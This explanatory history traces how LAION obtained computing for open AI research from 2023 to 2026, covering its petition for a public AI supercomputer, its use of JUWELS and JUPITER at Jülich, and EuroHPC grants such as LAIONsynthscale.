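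The support had probably ended before then, though neither side seems to have announced it. Stability was still providing computers for the ViT-G/14 that LAION released in January 2023. From July it was falling behind on the bills for those computers, which makes large new gifts unlikely. Smaller ones could have continued for a time, because lending out an idle GPU costs almost nothing extra if the rent is already due. The second half of 2023 is the best estimate for when the support ended. LAION had begun to call for publicly funded computing earlier that year, while Stability was still paying Amazon.

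## 2023 to 2026: the turn to European public supercomputers

On 29 March 2023, LAION published *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). LAION asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a shared research facility with at least 100,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), 25 times as many as Stability had in 2022. Public money would pay for the facility, elected institutions would oversee it, and researchers would use it to train open models as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. LAION took the idea from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which several governments fund jointly. The facility would also have safety laboratories for high-risk experiments, with graded security levels like those in biology laboratories.

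A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models. Schuhmann and colleagues replied that companies and governments would carry on in secret, while public researchers would lose the ability to check their work. They also warned against relying on "the benevolence of these powerful entities", meaning large technology companies, although LAION itself then relied on the support of a smaller one.

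Jitsev's reason was more practical. He, Wightman and other researchers had applied for time on public machines such as JUWELS and Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States. Hahn writes in *Open-source AI* that Jitsev considered even these too small compared with what industrial labs had.

The call's supporters included the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and Robin Rombach, the main author of Stable Diffusion. David Ha, head of strategy at LAION's corporate sponsor, Stability, also backed this public alternative. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) welcomed the call because European policy on open-source AI had so far been mostly about regulation. The petition gathered 3,627 signatures, but the organisers never submitted it, according to its openPetition page, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023).

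Opponents posted objections on the same page. Some feared that faster progress would raise the risk of catastrophe. Others accused LAION of taking artists' work and being "deeply entangled with Stability AI". Someone signing as Thomas Dietterich, the name of a well-known machine learning researcher in Oregon, supported such a facility but argued that the petition oversold large language models and that research needed more diverse approaches.

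In Smith (2023), *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, Schuhmann was asked whether a public AI supercomputer was like fighting gun violence with more guns. He answered that weapons exist to do damage, whereas AI is more like a magic wand that most people would use well. His answer does not address the critics' concern that a few people with a powerful model could do more harm than everyone else could prevent.

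### One machine or several

Schuhmann told Smith that the machine would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. Hahn reports in *Top researchers on the AI Act* that Schuhmann soon afterwards put the price of 25,000 GPUs, about the number thought to have trained GPT-4, at around €2 billion. At that rate, the 100,000 GPUs LAION had asked for would cost about €8 billion, so his first estimate was probably too low.

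Jitsev argued that all the GPUs had to be in one place. He estimated that splitting a GPT-4-sized training run among five sites with 5,000 GPUs each would make it at least ten times slower, because the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for data from the other sites. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine learning researcher in Tübingen who supported LAION's demands, doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on a single location and worried that one project could occupy the only machine for months. He preferred several clusters the size of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy.

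Europe's public machines have turned out closer to Schölkopf's plan. The largest is JUPITER, at Jülich. It has about 6,000 nodes with four chips each, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2025). Each chip combines a processor with an H100, the generation of NVIDIA GPU after the A100. That makes about 24,000 GPUs, a quarter of what LAION wanted and slightly fewer than the 25,000 its founders had called insufficient. An H100 is rated about three times as fast as an A100 for AI training, so JUPITER comes closer to what LAION called for if the comparison is with the GPUs LAION was using in 2023. It is further away if "state-of-the-art" means the chips that companies buy now.

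LAION cannot take credit for JUPITER. Jülich became the host site in June 2022 and the tender opened in January 2023, both before the call, according to a timeline by Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2025). The German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia bought the machine with EuroHPC, the European Union's joint undertaking for buying supercomputers and awarding time on them. JUPITER reached one exaflop, a billion billion operations per second, in November 2025. A year later it was still the most powerful supercomputer in Europe and among the top five in the world, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*.

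JUPITER also serves different users from the proposed facility. Scientists from many fields share it, and LAION has no special right to use it. Helmholtz's *Europe’s AI Booster* (2025) describes a programme that opens it to start-ups and industrial companies.

### Jülich after Stability

Jülich remained LAION's base after Stability's support ended. In June 2025, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues released openMaMMUT, an open version of a Google design that extends CLIP, in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. The model learns to match images with captions and also to write captions word by word. Four of the seven authors, including Jitsev and Cherti, list both LAION and Jülich as affiliations.

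The main model, openMaMMUT-L/14, took 35,300 GPU-hours on 1,024 A100s, or about a day and a half. It scored 80.3% on ImageNet, just above the much larger ViT-G/14, and used less than a sixth of H/14's GPU-hours. Better data explains much of the improvement. The ordinary L/14 trained in 2023 on the same DataComp data and the same number of samples came within about a point of openMaMMUT.

The training probably took place on JUWELS Booster, where the Jülich researchers had trained such models since 2021. But it could have taken place on Leonardo, which also has A100s, since Nezhurina and colleagues also thank EuroHPC for time on that machine.

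The experiments behind the model used about 2.27 million GPU-hours, far more than the model itself and more than twice the total for the 2022 OpenCLIP study. The group considered 15 model configurations, up from five, and 11 training lengths between 1.28 million and 3 billion samples, up from three. With these denser measurements, the group found that CLIP does better with little computing and MaMMUT overtakes it as computing increases, a crossover that a few large runs could easily have missed.

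Nezhurina and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computing time. Training normally lowers the learning rate on a schedule that depends on when the run will end, so each training length needs a separate run. With a constant learning rate, one run can provide measurements for every length along the way. They put the saving at 98%, but it is smaller based on the GPU-hours they report. Constant-rate runs on DataComp used 372,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.03 million for runs with the usual schedule, though the two totals may not cover the same set of experiments.

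The accounts also list the electricity use in the wrong unit. A total of 587,000 megawatt-hours would mean that each A100 drew a quarter of a megawatt. The unit must be kilowatt-hours, which gives a plausible 250 watts.

### Other machines and sponsors

LAION's members moved into language models with three further projects in 2025. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained small models on nine text datasets under identical conditions, so that others could compare their own results against them. *MixtureVitae* (2025) introduced a dataset made mostly from permissively licensed text. *OpenThoughts* (2025) produced 1.2 million worked answers to mathematics, coding and science questions, for training models to reason step by step.

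These projects needed many experiments, but each run could be fairly small. The largest open-sci-ref models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Such a run takes about 23,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what LAION's first L/14 used, assuming the A100s run at a typical 40% of their rated speed.

Like openMaMMUT, all three projects used JUWELS Booster through the Gauss Centre. They also used Leonardo and JURECA, a smaller machine at Jülich. Two of them got their JURECA time through the in-house route that Jülich shares with Aachen. Both openMaMMUT and open-sci-ref also had early access to JEDI, a prototype of JUPITER that Jülich installed in 2024.

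*OpenThoughts* had the widest range of sponsors. Its acknowledgements include the Toyota Research Institute, the Vista cluster in Texas, and computing centres in Dresden and Munich. WestAI, which had paid part of Cherti's and Jitsev's salaries in 2022, now contributed computing time too. The acknowledgements do not list how much of the work ran on each machine, and many of the researchers came from outside LAION. The project's total computing would therefore be a poor measure of LAION's own resources.

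All four papers used Leonardo time from the same EuroHPC grant, whose number suggests a 2023 call, the year Stability ran short of money. The grant probably belonged to SafeLMM, a project that EuroHPC JU describes as a collaboration with LAION, Jülich and the company Ontocord, among others. SafeLMM planned models with 7 to 34 billion parameters that could handle images and text in 31 languages. If the grant was SafeLMM's, it also supported work well outside that description, including a comparison of CLIP designs. EuroHPC lists LAION among the participating institutions, so LAION could at least join a European application under its own name, though the team still included scientists at Jülich and elsewhere.

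*MixtureVitae* thanks Robert Kaczmarczyk, another of LAION's founders, for coordinating the applications to EuroHPC. It also credits a second Leonardo grant, which belonged to MultiSynt, a project to create training text in several European languages. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025) puts the grant at 3 million GPU-hours and names the company Prompsit as its leader, so this was not LAION's allocation either.

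OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium that is developing open language models, has 10 million GPU-hours of its own. LAION cooperates with the consortium, and four open-sci-ref authors list both as affiliations, but LAION does not control how those hours are used.

### LAIONsynthscale

The largest allocation with LAION's name on it began in March 2026 and lasts 12 months. EuroHPC JU's *LAIONsynthscale* describes the project, which uses MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Barcelona, to create open datasets for training models that reason, use tools and handle images, sound and video.

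In the first of two work packages, the researchers plan to spend about 2.9 million GPU-hours generating data with existing models. They want to expand the *OpenThoughts* collection from 1.2 million worked answers to about 100 million, averaging about 10,000 tokens each. They also plan to generate about 100 million records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, and captions for about 300 million images, recordings and videos. All this data would total just over 2 trillion tokens. To finish within the planned GPU-hours, each GPU must average about 200 tokens per second. The team says it has measured its speed on MareNostrum 5 and considers the plan feasible.

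The second work package sets aside about 1.7 million GPU-hours for testing the data. The researchers will further train models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, then test them on mathematics, science, programming and tool use. They need these results to tell whether their 2 trillion tokens are any good.

The project's principal investigator is Robin Rombach, who backed LAION's call in 2023 and works for Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators. LAION is again named on a project led by a scientist at another organisation. The other partners include Jülich, the AI companies Prior Labs and Ellamind, two research institutes in Tübingen, and the supercomputing centres that run MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo. Hundreds of millions of detailed captions would clearly be useful to both Black Forest Labs and its competitors, and the partners promise to release everything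 openly.

The captions will come from Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. This is a little awkward for a project that EuroHPC presents as a contribution to European AI sovereignty, but the team can download the models and run them in Barcelona without asking Alibaba for access.

### Node-hours or GPU-hours?

EuroHPC lists the award as 4,560,000 node-hours. A node-hour is one server used for one hour, and each server in this part of MareNostrum 5 has four GPUs. Taken literally, that figure equals about 18.2 million GPU-hours.

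The unit is probably a mistake. The two work packages add up to about 4.6 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the published number. If the unit were right, EuroHPC would have awarded four times as much computing as the researchers planned to use, and the project would occupy nearly half of the 1,120 nodes in this part of the machine for a year.

However, EuroHPC sometimes gets the unit right. EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* lists 2.2 million node-hours on the same machine for a project to train European language models. Fraunhofer IAIS's *8.8 million GPU hours for multilingual LLMs* (2024), the announcement by one of the recipients, gives exactly four times that number in GPU-hours. Fraunhofer called the award one of the largest EuroHPC had made for language models. Read literally, the LAIONsynthscale figure would make LAIONsynthscale's award more than twice as large.

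The table converts several EuroHPC awards to GPU-hours. It assumes that the listed unit is correct for every project except LAIONsynthscale.

| Project | Machine | Listed size | GPU-hours | LAION's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLingua-GPT | MareNostrum 5 | 2.2 million node-hours | 8.8 million | none listed |
| LAIONsynthscale | MareNostrum 5 | 4.56 million "node-hours" | probably 4.56 million | partner |
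| MultiSynt, first award | Leonardo | 3 million GPU-hours | 3 million | not the leader |
| MultiSynt, second award | MareNostrum 5 | 500,000 node-hours | 2 million | none listed |
| FairCLIP | MareNostrum 5 | 32,000 node-hours | 128,000 | none listed |

EuroHPC JU's *FairCLIP* describes another group's attempt to train a less biased CLIP model. LAIONsynthscale received about 36 times as much computing time as that project. Even on the lower reading, the award is more than four times what the whole 2022 OpenCLIP study used and twice what the openMaMMUT study used, on faster chips. Spread evenly over the year, it amounts to about 520 GPUs running day and night. Training H/14 had used 824 GPUs at once, but for less than two weeks.

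### Applying again and again

The LAIONsynthscale allocation expires around the end of February 2027, and the partners will have to win another one to continue on the same scale. In 2023, Schuhmann had wanted a board that would decide quickly who could use the machine, subject only to basic security checks, but EuroHPC and the Gauss Centre still award fixed amounts of time to named projects.

LAION and its partners have more places to apply for computing time than in 2021. Researchers can request time on JUPITER through EuroHPC or the Gauss Centre, according to HPC.NRW. The Gauss Centre has also started a contest for AI projects, the Gauss AI Compute Competition, and chose its first ten winners in November 2025. But more groups now want GPUs for AI, including companies invited to apply through JUPITER's industry programme.

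Applicants also have to keep track of which machines are available. On 5 November 2026 Jülich shut down the JUWELS Cluster, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Farewell, JUWELS Cluster!* (2026). The Cluster, installed in 2018, was the older part of JUWELS and had mainly ordinary processors. LAION trained its models on the Booster, so it lost no GPUs in the shutdown.

Jülich does not seem to have announced when it will retire JUWELS Booster, which dates from 2020. If it lasts as long as the Cluster, it will run until about 2028. But Jülich switched off the JURECA Booster after only five years, and had taken 400 of its nodes offline a year earlier to free electricity for a newer system, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *JURECA Booster to Be Decommissioned in October* (2022). JUWELS Booster is already more than five years old.

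JUPITER is the natural replacement for JUWELS Booster, but researchers have to rebuild and retest some of their software to move there. JUPITER's main processors are Arm-based, while JUWELS Booster's AMD processors use a different instruction set. The early access to JEDI gave Jitsev's group a head start, and the LAIONsynthscale team has already tested parts of its data pipeline on JUPITER.
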